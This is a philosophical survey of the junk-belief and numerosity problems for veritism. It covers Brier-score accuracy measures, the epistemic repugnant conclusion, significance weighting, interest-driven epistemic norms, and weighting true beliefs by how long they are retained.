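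The last row of the table shows that all three scores rank ten trivial truths above the original set, no matter how important the ten truths in that set are, because the trivial set contains no errors. Changing how a score combines the items can discourage a person from adding more trivia, but it can't solve this problem, because the score still wouldn't depend on what her beliefs are about.

### Credences and the zero point

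With credences, whether padding improves a score can depend on what looks like a mere convention. Many philosophers measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth. For a credence *c*, it is (1 − *c*)² if the proposition is true and *c*² if it is false. A credence of 0.99 therefore scores 0.0001 if the proposition is true and 0.9801 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

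To treat accuracy as something good, we need a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. One option is to put a minus sign in front of the score. A credence of 0.99 in a truth then scores −(1 − 0.99)² = −0.0001, so each truth that a person adds at that credence slightly lowers her total. Another option is to subtract the Brier score from 1. The same credence then scores 1 − (1 − 0.99)² = 0.9999, so each addition raises her total by nearly a full point. A hundred additions would lower her total by 0.01 on the first version and raise it by 99.99 on the second.

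More generally, we can subtract the Brier score from any constant *k*. A person with credences in *n* propositions then gets *nk* minus the sum of her Brier scores. If two people have credences in the same propositions, *nk* is the same for both, so *k* doesn't affect which of them scores higher. If one of them has credences in 100 more propositions, she gets an extra 100*k* just for having those credences, before their Brier scores are subtracted.

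If *k* is 0, an opinion can never improve a person's score. Setting it at 1 is too generous, since even a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood scores 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. An appealing compromise is 0.25, which gives a credence of 0.5 a score of zero whether the proposition is true or false, so being completely undecided about a coin toss doesn't change a person's score. A credence of 0.99 then scores 0.2499 in a truth and −0.7301 in a falsehood.

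Padding still pays at this setting. If a person's credence in a new proposition is *c*, she can work out the average score she should expect from it:

*c*[0.25 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *c*)(0.25 − *c*²) = 0.25 − *c*(1 − *c*) = (*c* − 0.5)².

A square is never negative, so she never expects to lose by forming an opinion, and she expects to gain unless her credence is exactly 0.5. If she is 60% sure that a passing stranger owns a dog, she expects to gain 0.01 from this opinion.

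### A vast number of slightly accurate opinions

The tiny gains add up. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Brian Talbot compares the resulting problem to one in population ethics, the study of how the number of people and the quality of their lives affect how good the world is. If the best world is the one with the most total well-being, then for any world full of very happy people, there is a better world with enough additional people, even though everyone's life there is barely worth living. Derek Parfit, who discussed this result in 1984, named it the repugnant conclusion.

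A similar question arises for credences, because people don't have opinions about everything, and they meet new questions and acquire new concepts. Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that such changes can be rational or irrational. Theories that compare belief states by their epistemic value have usually compared only states with the same concepts. According to Talbot, Carr also pointed out that adding up accuracy leads to an epistemic repugnant conclusion: for any good set of credences, there is a better set in which every credence is only slightly accurate.

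For example, suppose that *k* is 0.25 and a scientist has a credence of 0.99 in each of 1,000 important truths. Her score is 1,000 × 0.2499 = 249.9. A credence of 0.501 in a truth scores only 0.25 − 0.499² = 0.000999, but someone with just over 250,000 such credences would outscore her, even though he barely leans towards believing any of those truths.

Talbot asks readers to compare near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint inklings, each about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary point in space and time. He thinks no number of inklings could be better. To test whether this judgement reflects how useful wisdom is, he suggests replacing the wisdom with elegant theorems that have no practical use, and the judgement stays the same.

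Some people may distrust their intuitions about such enormous numbers and accept the conclusion. That would be awkward for the philosophers Talbot has in mind, who want to justify rules of rational thinking by showing that following them leads to more accurate credences. This justification works only if accuracy is worth having. If a mind that nobody would want can have a high accuracy score, the score seems to measure something other than the kind of accuracy worth having.

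Setting *k* at 0 avoids the conclusion, because every inkling then lowers the score. But a person who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions then scores 0, the same as an omniscient being. Someone who is extremely confident of every contingent truth (one that could have been otherwise), but not quite certain of any, scores below 0, which is worse than the person with a single belief. Talbot credits Carr with the further objection that forming an uncertain opinion about a new contingent question can never raise a person's score and may lower it, so the safest policy is never to consider anything new.

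Averaging the accuracy of a person's credences fails for a similar reason. Like the share in the earlier example, the average gives the person with one certainty the same score as the omniscient being. Talbot notes that Carr and Richard Pettigrew have both made this objection.

Proofs about rational credences often compare only credences in the same propositions, and Pettigrew has defended this restriction. Talbot accepts it as a claim about rationality, since what a person ought to do also depends only on the options open to her. But he denies that comparisons of value are impossible across different propositions. An omniscient being is better off epistemically than a person who is certain of only one truth, and it would still be better off if it had no opinion about that truth. The restriction protects the proofs, but it gives no guidance on which propositions to have opinions about, and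 the junk objection concerns that question.

Talbot also considers giving positive value only to very accurate credences. We can do this by choosing a small *k*, such as 0.01. A credence in a truth then has to be above 0.9 to score above zero, and a credence of 0.501 loses about 0.24, so inklings no longer add up to a positive total. But a credence of 0.8 in a truth loses 0.03. A man who thinks on good evidence that his friend is probably at home, and is right, would score better if he had no opinion. A high standard also doesn't keep out junk, because people can be as certain of trivia as of anything else. Someone who is certain of a thousand truths about commas would still score 10 points for them.

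Talbot concludes that the only plausible solution is that even accurate credences in certain propositions have no epistemic value, or almost none. A fixed discount wouldn't be enough. If an accurate credence about a particle were worth a millionth of one about chemistry, the same conclusion would follow with a million times as many particles.

This solution has a serious drawback. One of the main achievements of the accuracy approach is an argument that credences should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a particular coin toss in 1950 landed heads, and 0.6 that it did not. These are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. However the coin landed, one credence is 0.4 from the truth and the other is 0.6, so the Brier scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If both credences were 0.5, the sum would be 0.25 + 0.25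 = 0.5. The coherent pair is more accurate however the coin landed, so according to the argument it is irrational to keep the incoherent one.

But if accuracy about this coin has no value, the person loses nothing of value by being incoherent about it, and the argument gives her no reason to change. Talbot argues that once some propositions have little or no value, the standard accuracy arguments for coherence fail, and that the approach has no other way to show that all of everyone's credences should be coherent. Incoherent credences about a coin that nobody remembers still look like a mistake, though, like the man's belief about the phone number.

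## Giving more weight to truths that matter

Many epistemologists already accept that some truths matter more than others, which fits Talbot's conclusion that some accurate opinions are worth almost nothing. Significance weighting builds this into the score by giving each proposition a weight, *w*, according to how important its subject is, and multiplying the value of a belief by that weight. A true belief then adds *wR* to the score, and a false one subtracts *wW*. A truth about combustion might have a weight of 1, while junk would have a tiny weight or none.

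To test this idea, suppose Tom has no interest in lakes. While waiting for a bus, he hears the fact about Great Bear Lake from a friend who has just looked at an atlas. Tom didn't ask, but listening is no trouble, and he has nothing better to think about. Like the woman with the atlas, he seems free to take the fact in or let it pass.

### How small the weight must be

Suppose again that *R* is 1 and *W* is 4, and that Tom is 99% sure that his friend is right. Without weights, believing has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95. A weight of 0.001 reduces this to 0.00095, which is still more than the zero he would get for withholding judgement. If he ought to hold the beliefs worth most, he still ought to believe the fact about the lake. In general, the expected score is now

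*w*[*pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*],

and for any weight above zero this is positive at exactly the same credences as before. A small weight may help a veritist answer DePaul, but it doesn't free Tom from believing junk.

Jeffrey Dunn (2023) notes in *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* that some veritists treat significant truths as much more valuable than insignificant ones, perhaps incomparably so. If they are incomparably more valuable, no number of truths about commas could outweigh the one about oxygen. But this makes no difference in Tom's case, because he isn't choosing between the lake and something significant.

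With a weight of exactly zero, believing and withholding both score zero, so Tom may do either. That is the right result for Tom, but a weight of zero also removes the penalty for error, both for him and for the man with the phone number. Tom could ignore his friend and decide, for no reason, that the largest lake is in Nova Scotia, and his score would not change.

A veritist does better to give junk a weight of zero whether it is true or false than to reduce the weight of truths alone and leave the full penalty on falsehoods. Under the second scheme, the man would lose 4 points if his baseless belief about the phone number were false. But Tom's expected score for believing his friend would be −0.01 × 4 = −0.04, so he ought not to believe him, which is no improvement on requiring him to. Even if the truth had a weight of 0.001, Tom would need to be more than 99.97% sure before believing it.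 A veritist who gives all junk a weight of zero must then explain in some other way what is wrong with careless beliefs about it.

### Interests and explanatory power

The simplest source for the weights is what people want to know. According to Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm in *Getting it Right* (2012), Goldman holds that a true belief has value only if it answers a question that the believer or her society of inquirers wants answered. Duncan Pritchard, in *In Defence of Veritism* (2021), instead takes Goldman to say that people should have as many true beliefs as possible, which presupposes that all truths are equally valuable. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm cite a specific passage in Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), while Pritchard cites the book in general and some later papers. Both could be partly right, since someone might set aside uninteresting questions and then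 give every remaining truth equal weight.

The value of a fact depends on whose interests count. If only Tom's count, the fact about lakes is worth nothing to him, because he doesn't want to know about lakes. But other people do, including geographers, quiz writers and whoever compiled the atlas. If the interests of his whole society count, the fact has some value even for Tom, and the original problem returns.

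Relying on each person's own interests has a drawback too. For someone with no curiosity about nature and no practical use for science, the truth about how stars form would be as worthless as the truth about the lake. Many people would say this person is missing something.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm try to avoid this result while still treating significance as a matter of human psychology. They follow David Hume, who explained the love of truth by the satisfaction people get from thinking through difficult problems. Curiosity varies, but people expect one another to see the point of profound questions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observes that we tolerate much variation but regard people as pathological if they obsess about trifles or are completely dull. On this view, someone fascinated by trifles for their own sake isn't strictly mistaken, but others find him very hard to understand.

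The weight could instead come from a feature of the proposition, such as its power to explain other things. The fact that combustion needs oxygen explains why a blanket puts out a small fire and why a candle goes out in a sealed jar. Explanatory power doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so a person bored by chemistry still misses something by not knowing this fact. This weighting also deals with disjunctions, since the fact that copper conducts electricity better explains anything that "copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine" could explain.

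But explanatory power doesn't always match what seems worth knowing. A woman may badly want to find out what happened to her great-grandfather, though the answer would explain very little else. The lake's size also explains something, such as why the atlas puts the lake at the top of a list. If any explanatory power gives a truth some weight, Tom ought to believe his friend after all. A cut-off would solve this, but someone would have to justify where to put it.

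Counting the further truths that follow from a proposition is no better. Pritchard grants that important truths usually lead to more truths than trivial ones do, but sees no reason why they always must. For example, anyone who learns that a phone book is in alphabetical order can work out thousands of facts about which name comes before which.

Some truths might even hinder understanding. Dunn mentions the argument that understanding why there was a run on a bank requires ignoring many details, such as the number of hairs on each depositor's head. One might reply that only limited minds need to ignore them. But Dunn warns that if ideal understanding differs so much from ours, our intuitions about it may be a poor guide to what is epistemically valuable.

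### Whether weighting abandons veritism

Critics object that a veritist who weights truths has given up veritism. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm illustrate the problem with two beliefs, that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and that the number of people who have visited the David Hume memorial is even. Even if both are true, the belief about the universe seems worth more, and not just because it might lead to further truths. Since the two beliefs are equally true, something other than truth must account for the difference, and that looks like a second basic epistemic value. Susan Haack, in a 1993 passage that Hu quotes, does divide the goal of inquiry into truth and importance. She notes that truths are much easier to get if one doesn't mind their being trivial.

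Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm reply that veritism is the view that *only* true beliefs have basic epistemic value, which doesn't imply that *all* of them do. Hu compares this to the claim that only human beings can philosophise, which doesn't imply that every human being can, or that those who can are equally good at it. A veritist can therefore consistently say that Tom's belief about the lake would be worth nothing.

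She still has to explain why the belief about the universe is worth more. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm define epistemic value by the goals of inquiry, and inquiry as asking and answering questions. A significant truth answers a question that people want answered. On their view, significance measures how much epistemic value a true belief has, and isn't a second good separate from its truth.

A veritist can give more weight to truths about important subjects without treating importance as a second source of value, because a false belief gets no credit for the importance of its subject. Similarly, a shop that doubles its hourly rate on Sundays still pays only for work, and staff who stay at home on a Sunday earn nothing. But an employee who asks why the Sunday rate is double won't be satisfied to hear that only work earns money. The veritist also has to explain why importance adds weight to a truth,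 and can't do so by appealing to truth alone.

Hu thinks Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm contradict themselves. They treat truth as the only property with basic value, so truth should fully explain the value of the belief about the universe, but they also admit that it can't. He adds that they confuse the claim that only true beliefs have basic value with the claim that only the property of being true does. If the property itself were valuable, a truth would have epistemic value even if nobody believed it.

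Hu's own proposal keeps the claim about true beliefs and drops the claim about the property of being true. Neither truth nor significance has value by itself, but a belief that is both true and significant has basic value as a whole. This works like multiplication, where the product is zero if either factor is zero. If the fact about the lake has no significance, a true belief about it has no value. Hu also allows that trivial truths may have a little significance, in which case believing them has proportionate value. That is enough to answer DePaul, but it would bring back Tom's duty to believe.

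An opponent might object that a belief's intrinsic value can depend only on its intrinsic properties, meaning those it has regardless of its relations to other things. The philosopher G. E. Moore held a principle of this kind. Significance seems to fail this test because it depends on a belief's relation to people's questions. Hu replies that if the forger Han van Meegeren had made a perfect copy of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, it would have had the same intrinsic properties as the original but would seem less valuable because it wouldn't have been innovative. Hu also points out that truth itself is a relation, since a belief is true if it corresponds to reality. This second reply doesn't rely on judgments about the value of paintings, and it implies that a veritist who counted only intrinsic properties would have to leave out truth as well.

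Dunn agrees that a veritist can hold that only some true beliefs have value, but he argues that some restrictions would make the view no longer distinctively veritist. For example, if knowledge is the only basic epistemic value, then only true beliefs have basic value, because nobody can know a falsehood. Yet philosophers usually treat that view as a rival to veritism. Hu's proposal faces the same difficulty because he leaves open what other property a true belief needs in order to have value. If it needed the support of good evidence, a rival theory would again count as veritism.

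Dunn looks for a better defence in an older dispute about John Stuart Mill. Mill held that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, but that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. Critics suspected him of bringing in a second value. Dunn assumes, for the sake of argument, that Mill meant some pleasures are worth more because they come from people's higher faculties. The pleasure of solving an equation could then be worth more than an equally intense pleasure from a warm bath, even if solving equations without pleasure would be worth nothing. A veritist can give significance a similar role.

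Dunn concludes that the veritist can avoid the charge of abandoning veritism, but that doing so creates a new problem about what people do as well as what they believe. A veritist might reply that epistemic obligations apply only to beliefs. Dunn answers that a theory on which people should promote epistemic value has no principled reason for that restriction, because people can promote it by acting as well as by believing.

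This is especially awkward if the weights depend on interests. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm accept that a large bet on whether the number of visitors to the Hume memorial is even could make that question significant. Suppose Tom has picked up a thousand facts about lakes that don't interest him. He could raise his score by betting on them, or by becoming interested in lakes, without learning anything or correcting any mistakes. If epistemic obligations cover actions, he ought to do this unless he could do something better. A veritist could instead base the weights on Tom's present interests. But then someone about to begin a new career would get no credit for learning about a field that will soon fascinate her.

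### What a good inquirer would care about

Pritchard bases the weight on the character of a good inquirer. He uses a version of Treanor's two doors, with a deep truth about the universe behind one and the twelfth item on a café menu behind the other. He argues in *In Defence of Veritism* that anyone who cares about the truth would choose the deep truth, so the preference is not evidence of a value other than truth.

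Pritchard responds in the same way to an objection about whole inquiries, which he finds clearly stated in Catherine Elgin's work. Suppose a chemist can spend a year either on a problem she has a one-in-five chance of solving or on learning 10,000 phone book entries. If every truth counts equally, she should choose the phone book. If solving the problem is worth 1, the research has an expected value of 0.2, and it beats the phone book only if each entry is worth less than 0.00002. Pritchard says that nobody who cares about the truth in the way veritism requires would choose the phone book, though he doesn't suggest a number for the weight of each entry.

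Pritchard proposes starting with the intellectually virtuous inquirer and working back to what is epistemically good. The usual order is to decide what is good first and then describe a good inquirer as someone who pursues it. In *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth* (2019), he contrasts intellectual virtues, such as being observant, with faculties such as eyesight. People are born able to see, and their eyes give them true beliefs whether or not they care about the truth. They become observant by imitating observant people, and they have to want to find things out. This love of truth is a desire for "substantive cognitive contact with reality", which a large collection of trivial beliefs would not provide.

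Pritchard considers a case close to Tom's. He writes that no sensible person would want a trivial truth, even if getting it took no effort, and concludes that such a truth seems to have no value at all. Tom therefore has no duty to believe his friend.

The example of the two doors doesn't establish this. It suggests that a good inquirer prefers the deep truth if she can have only one, but Tom doesn't have to give up a deep truth to learn about the lake. Pritchard must also claim that a sensible person wouldn't want a trivial truth even if she gave up nothing to get it. That is less obvious, since plenty of curious people would be pleased to hear about Great Bear Lake.

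Pritchard's account also risks circularity. If truths are substantial because good inquirers prefer them, then being substantial can't explain why good inquirers prefer them. Pritchard describes substantial truths as those that give a grip on the nature of things, but he doubts that anyone could make this precise. He replies that his critics already rely on the idea of a good inquirer when they say that she would choose the deep truth. That is fair, but his critics need only a judgement about one pair of doors, while Pritchard needs an account of good inquirers that explains which truths they would value and why.

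Other philosophers question whether Pritchard's view is still veritism. He discusses a gambler who believes that her number will come up at roulette and is right. He thinks that this lucky guess gives her no contact with reality, so her belief has no final epistemic value until she sees the result. Benjamin McCraw (2023), in *Duncan Pritchard on the Epistemic Value of Truth*, objects that traditional veritism does give value to such beliefs. If only well-grounded true beliefs have value, he argues, there are two ways to understand Pritchard's position short of giving up veritism altogether. Pritchard may be revising veritism, if veritists always cared about well-grounded truth but expressed themselves imprecisely, or replacing it, if what matters is forming beliefs virtuously.

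McCraw interprets a substantial truth as one that the believer hasn't reached by luck. Tom's case shows why that can't be enough. His friend has just checked an atlas, so Tom's belief will be well grounded if he believes his friend, but it will be about a lake that doesn't interest him. Pritchard can give this belief no value only by separately requiring that the truth itself be worth having.

*Pritchard's Case for Veritism* raises a different objection. A virtuous inquirer plausibly values knowledge and justified belief for their own sake, not only as means to the truth. If so, starting from the good inquirer leads to several basic epistemic values. Pritchard answered earlier arguments of this kind by saying that wanting to know something is part of caring about the truth, just as a chef tastes her food because she cares about making it delicious. The comparison works well for a chef checking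 a sauce, but it is less clear that people value knowledge only as a way of checking that they have reached the truth.

In *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, Ernest Sosa (2021) imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing everything in the Encyclopedia Britannica. He argues that even if every word is true, this is not entirely good, even from an epistemic point of view. Weighting truths by subject matter can't explain why, because the encyclopedia contains many important truths. Pritchard can say that brainwashing gives people facts without the understanding that a good inquirer wants. But then the value of a belief depends on how someone came to hold it and what else they understand, as well as on what the belief is about.

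### Limits in the rules of belief

Another approach keeps the value of true beliefs the same and changes the rules about which ones people should form. Consider the rule that someone who believes A, and believes that if A is true then so is B, should come to believe B. Daniel Drucker's *Questioning Epistemic Requirements* (2019) gives a counterexample. Helena believes that anyone who likes Mizoguchi's films also likes Kurosawa's. While rushing for a train, she overhears a stranger say that he likes Mizoguchi. The rule implies that she should conclude that he likes Kurosawa. But she is trying to find her platform, and it seems reasonable for her not to.

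The most popular solution is to add a condition that the person cares whether B is true. Drucker traces this solution to Harman's 1986 book *Change in View* and also cites Jane Friedman's "Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology". Drucker points out that the same reasoning applies to the rule that people should believe what their evidence strongly supports. With the condition added, that rule doesn't require Tom to believe his friend, because Tom doesn't care which lake is the largest. Nor does it require Friedman's woman looking for her water bottle to form beliefs about the highlighter.

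This approach has an advantage over giving junk a weight of zero, because its condition limits only the duty to form new beliefs. A separate rule against believing things contrary to the evidence needs no such condition, so it can still apply to the man with the phone number even if he doesn't care about the last digit. Similarly, Tom may ignore the lake, but he would break this rule if he believed it was in Nova Scotia.

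Harman's own principle against cluttering the mind is stronger than this. Read strictly, it forbids Tom from believing what his friend tells him, despite his excellent evidence. But nobody would think he had reasoned badly if he believed it. The principle is sensible as a general warning against filling one's mind with trivia, but too strict as a rule about each belief.

Both the condition about caring and the principle about clutter lead to what Friedman's title calls interest-driven epistemology, in which what people ought to believe depends on their interests as well as their evidence. Drucker notes that many philosophers are uneasy about this. Gélineau's example of Paola, a landlord, shows one reason why. If Paola doesn't care whether her building is safe, the condition about caring excuses her from forming a belief about it, even when she has the safety report in her hands. But she would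 still be at fault, so the rule she breaks can't be one that applies only if she cares.

Drucker thinks that the condition is ad hoc, and tries to explain why caring matters. He argues that a rule of rationality should apply only to options that a person ought to be considering. For beliefs, these are mainly possible answers to the questions she has, and to have a question is to want to know its answer. Helena isn't asking whether the stranger likes Kurosawa, and Tom isn't asking about lakes, so forming beliefs about these things isn't normally one of their options.

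On Drucker's view, people sometimes ought to have questions they don't have. If a woman is about to conclude that Oscar's dog is a Labrador, she should consider whether it might be a golden retriever, because the two breeds are similar. This makes the rules less dependent on what people care about. It doesn't obviously help with Paola, though, since her duty to ask about the building comes from her job and not from any conclusion she is about to draw.

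Drucker also doubts that clutter is a good reason to restrict the rules, because he never stores most of the beliefs he forms in long-term memory. The same is probably true of most people. Someone crossing a road forms beliefs about each car's position and loses them within seconds. Tom may likewise believe his friend and forget about the lake before the bus arrives. Such a brief belief takes up almost no room, so the danger of clutter gives Tom little reason to avoid it.

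A defender of the restriction might say instead that rules without it would require people to form infinitely many beliefs. Drucker replies that there are other ways to limit the rules, and that people often care about an unlimited number of propositions anyway. Someone who loves arithmetic might be interested in the answer to every sum, but she has no duty to work them all out.

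## Giving more weight to true beliefs that last

Tom may forget the fact about Great Bear Lake before his bus arrives, but he has believed since his schooldays that combustion needs oxygen. The scores discussed so far ignore this difference because they apply to the beliefs a person holds at one time. Michal Masny's *Junk, Numerosity, and the Demands of Epistemic Consequentialism* (*Erkenntnis*, 2023) defends a version of epistemic consequentialism that takes it into account. This version rests on the claims that the final epistemic value of a true belief depends at least partly on how long the person keeps it, and that human psychology limits which beliefs people keep and for how long. Masny argues that a consequentialist who accepts both claims can avoid the numerosity problem and the junk problem, which he illustrates with the fact about Great Bear Lake.

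Retention weighting means valuing a true belief partly by how long the believer keeps it. Masny's two claims leave open how to measure the value of time and how the limits of memory remove the duty to believe junk. The formula and arguments below reconstruct how such a view could work, and Masny's own version may differ.

### Belief-minutes

The simplest formula multiplies each true belief's weight, *w*, by the time for which the person keeps it, *d*, and adds up the results:

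*V* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose every weight is 1 and we measure time in minutes. The unit is then a belief-minute, or one true belief held for one minute. A person who picks up 100 junk beliefs and keeps each for two minutes gets 200 belief-minutes. A person who keeps a single true belief for ten years gets 10 × 365.25 × 24 × 60 = 5,259,600, or about 5.26 million. Matching that total would take more than 2.6 million two-minute beliefs.

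Consequentialists about pleasure already count time this way, since they value an hour of a pleasure more than a minute of it. Adding time to veritism also seems less suspicious than adding importance. Critics say that giving extra weight to important truths brings in a second basic value, but believing a truth for longer looks like more of the same good. A veritist can give every truth a weight of 1 and still say that most junk is worth next to nothing, because people soon forget most of it.

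Weighting truths only by how long someone keeps them doesn't resolve DePaul's complaint, however. A truth about commas kept for ten years would still be worth as much as a truth about oxygen kept for ten years. Masny says only that value depends *at least in part* on retention, which leaves room for other weights.

Adding up the number of truths a person holds during each minute of her life gives the same total. If she holds three during one minute and five during the next, she has eight belief-minutes. The formula therefore doesn't change how people compare at any given moment, when someone with more junk in mind still scores higher. Junk does badly only because it tends not to last, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about human memory.

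### Tom at the bus stop again

If Tom believes his friend and forgets about the lake two minutes later, he gains only 2 belief-minutes. But as long as he gives up nothing of equal value, a rule of maximising belief-minutes still requires him to believe his friend.

Retention weighting helps by making it much more likely that he gives up something when he learns the fact about the lake. Suppose he could spend the same two seconds going over a friend's new address, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that doing so makes the difference between forgetting the address at once and remembering it for ten years. His expected gain is about 5,260 belief-minutes. On a simple count of beliefs, going over the address would gain him nothing, since he already knows it, while the fact about the lake would add one to his total. When beliefs are weighted by how long they last, almost anything that helps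 him remember what he knows is worth more than a fact he is about to forget.

This comparison is a little too favourable, because people occasionally remember an odd fact all their lives. If Tom has one chance in 10,000 of remembering the lake for sixty years, that chance alone adds about 3,156 expected belief-minutes. The address still scores higher, but by much less. A decision should depend on the average time Tom can expect to keep such facts, and a few long-remembered facts can account for nearly all of that average.

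A defender might add a minimum, so that a belief counts only if it lasts at least a day. If Tom were certain to forget a belief at the bus stop, it would then be worth nothing. But he can't be certain, and even a small chance of remembering it for life makes its expected value positive. Like a weight of zero for junk, a minimum would also leave some errors unpenalized. The man who reads a phone number ending in 3 and believes that it ends in 7 would lose nothing if he forgot the number within a minute.

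So Tom escapes the duty to believe junk only because he has better uses for his attention. But if he must do whatever is worth most, he now has a duty to spend his wait going over addresses. This solves the junk problem, since an address is worth knowing. Yet nobody thinks a man who daydreams at a bus stop is failing as a thinker. A scalar consequentialist can say that going over addresses would merely be better, but she never had to say that Tom ought to believe junk in the first place.

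### A library and a limited memory

Retention weighting does better with the numerosity problem. Suppose a woman could read 1,000 true sentences in an hour. She would keep five of the resulting beliefs for ten years and lose each of the others within ten minutes. The 995 short-lived beliefs come to at most 9,950 belief-minutes and the five lasting ones to about 26.3 million, so the five account for more than 99.9% of the value. If she would keep about five however many sentences she read, she could skip most of the reading and lose almost none of the value.

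This reply depends on a limit on how much people remember, whichever beliefs they keep, but the reply to the junk problem depends on people forgetting junk in particular. If people forgot at random, a fact about commas would be as likely to last as a fact about combustion. The woman in the library would still need only a handful of beliefs, but they might as well all be about commas.

Retention weighting would leave tacitly believed disjunctions just as far ahead of the beliefs they are built from as a simple count does. If someone tacitly believes that copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine, that belief lasts as long as her belief about copper does. Ten independent beliefs that she keeps for ten years come to about 53 million belief-minutes, and their 1,013 disjunctions come to 5.3 billion.

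We can avoid this problem by saying that she doesn't yet believe the disjunctions. In *Autonomy, Agency, and the Value of Enduring Beliefs*, Jason Kawall illustrates a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Robert Audi, between already believing something and merely being disposed to form the belief. On Monday, Fred works out that 315 + 22 = 337. On Tuesday he meets the same question and remembers the answer. Barney meets it for the first time on Tuesday and works it out. Both woke up on Tuesday ready to answer "337", but only Fred already believed that this was the sum.

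Like Barney, someone who has never considered the disjunction about copper has no belief to keep. If she forms all 1,013 disjunctions, she will probably forget most of them within minutes. This reply also implies that people who have never asked themselves whether a week has fewer than 400 days don't believe that it does. A veritist who finds that hard to accept could say instead that they do believe it, but that only stored beliefs earn credit for how long they last.

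### Why keeping a belief might matter

Kawall gives the fullest case for caring about how long beliefs last, although he isn't trying to solve the junk problem. He thinks philosophers are wrong to compare beliefs to actions, such as an archer's shot that hits the target, because an action is over once someone has performed it. In his view, beliefs are more like desires, which stay with a person and help make her who she is.

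He imagines students who follow a lecture and understand why a certain form of argument is a fallacy. Two days later, several of them have forgotten nearly everything. If reaching that understanding were enough for success, they would have succeeded completely, but something has clearly gone wrong. He also imagines a person who constantly gains new knowledge, never learning the same thing twice, but keeps each belief for only five seconds.

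If this person learns one truth a second, she acquires 86,400 a day. But she never holds more than five at once, so the formula gives her the same number of belief-minutes as someone who holds five beliefs all day. That seems about right, or even generous.

Another of Kawall's cases is harder. A woman with amnesia can't form new long-term memories, and she relearns the same piece of information every few hours. Kawall says she is hardly a model for other thinkers. But if she relearns the information as soon as she forgets it, she believes it nearly all the time, so her total is nearly the same as that of someone who learned it once. A defender can reply that she could have used the relearning time for something else. He could also give extra credit for unbroken retention, but he would then have to explain why a gap of a few seconds matters so much.

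Kawall argues that people need lasting and accessible beliefs to govern their own lives. A person can't keep a promise to herself if she forgets making it, or develop a friendship if she forgets her friend every night. The beliefs must also generally be true, because a patient who is wrong about the risks of an operation may make a choice that doesn't reflect what she cares about. On this account, a lasting true belief matters because of its place in someone's life, and Kawall doesn't add up belief-minutes. Tom could remember the fact about Great Bear Lake for sixty years without it having any such place in his life, and Kawall's argument would then give us no reason to value it. For Masny, in contrast, how long a true belief lasts affects its *final* epistemic value.

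### Stable knowledge and truth now

Philosophers have connected knowledge with stability since Plato. In his dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide who knows the road to the town of Larissa will get a traveller there, but so will one who merely has a true opinion about it. Guy Axtell's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* opens with this example. Socrates says knowledge is worth more because true opinions tend to run away unless people tie them down by working out why they are true.

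Kawall discusses a modern version from Timothy Williamson, in which knowledge tends to last longer than mere true belief because it is less likely to be lost when misleading evidence turns up. Kawall also refers to work by Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson on a related idea, that knowledge makes further true beliefs more likely. A guide who knows the road has used a good method, such as reading a map, and will probably use it again, so she is more likely to be right about the next road.

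These accounts explain why knowledge is better than a true belief that falls short of it. Retention weighting concerns how much any true belief is worth, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. Knowledge also doesn't always outlast a lucky guess. If Tom relies on his friend's atlas, he knows which lake is the largest, and it would take strong evidence to change his mind. He may still forget the answer in two minutes, because good evidence protects a belief against counter-evidence, not against forgetting. A stubborn man who correctly guesses that his house is built on clay may hold on to that belief for fifty years with no evidence. On the formula with equal weights, his guess is worth far more than Tom's knowledge.

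Retention weighting conflicts more directly with Richard Foley's view that the goal is truth *now*, on which a belief that will last a minute is as good as one that will last a lifetime. Once the future counts, a person can again do well overall by believing something against the evidence. Suppose a student believes she has an exam tomorrow, although her evidence is against it and the belief is false. She loses 4 points for each day of the error, which lasts one day. But because of it she revises all evening and learns ten facts that she keeps for a year. At one point per fact per day, she earns 3,650 points, so by this calculation she ought to have the false belief.

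Not everyone regards this kind of result as absurd. *Rational Structures in Learning and Memory* argues that people should sometimes believe things in a way that their current evidence doesn't warrant, if this helps them acquire evidence later. But that claim is about special cases of learning, and few people would extend it to the student's exam. A more cautious supporter of retention weighting could use present evidence to decide which answer to a question a person may believe, and consider how long beliefs last only when deciding which questions are worth her time. The student should then believe that she has no exam, though it would still be good for her to revise.

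### What forgetting is for

Kourken Michaelian argues in *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2010) that the limits of human memory that Masny points to are not merely unfortunate. He thinks that normal human forgetting, which most people see as a failure, comes close to being a virtue, midway between forgetting too much and remembering too much. This virtue requires forgetting the right things as well as the right amount.

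He reserves the word "forgetting" for the loss of information from long-term memory. Like Drucker, he thinks that most beliefs never reach long-term memory. Information that does reach it rarely disappears altogether, but people mostly lose access to what they have "forgotten". They recognise such items more often than chance would predict, relearn them faster than new ones, and often recall them when given the right cue.

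Gilbert Harman argued against mental clutter partly because long-term storage has limited room. Michaelian replies that for practical purposes there is plenty of room. He cites the memory researchers Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, who liken memory to scaffolding because the more of it a person has built, the more places there are to attach something new. The real limit is on retrieval. When someone tries to recall her phone number, she has to search her memory and discard any old numbers that turn up. When more records are accessible, this takes longer and confusion is more likely. Forgetting therefore helps people recall what they need quickly and accurately.

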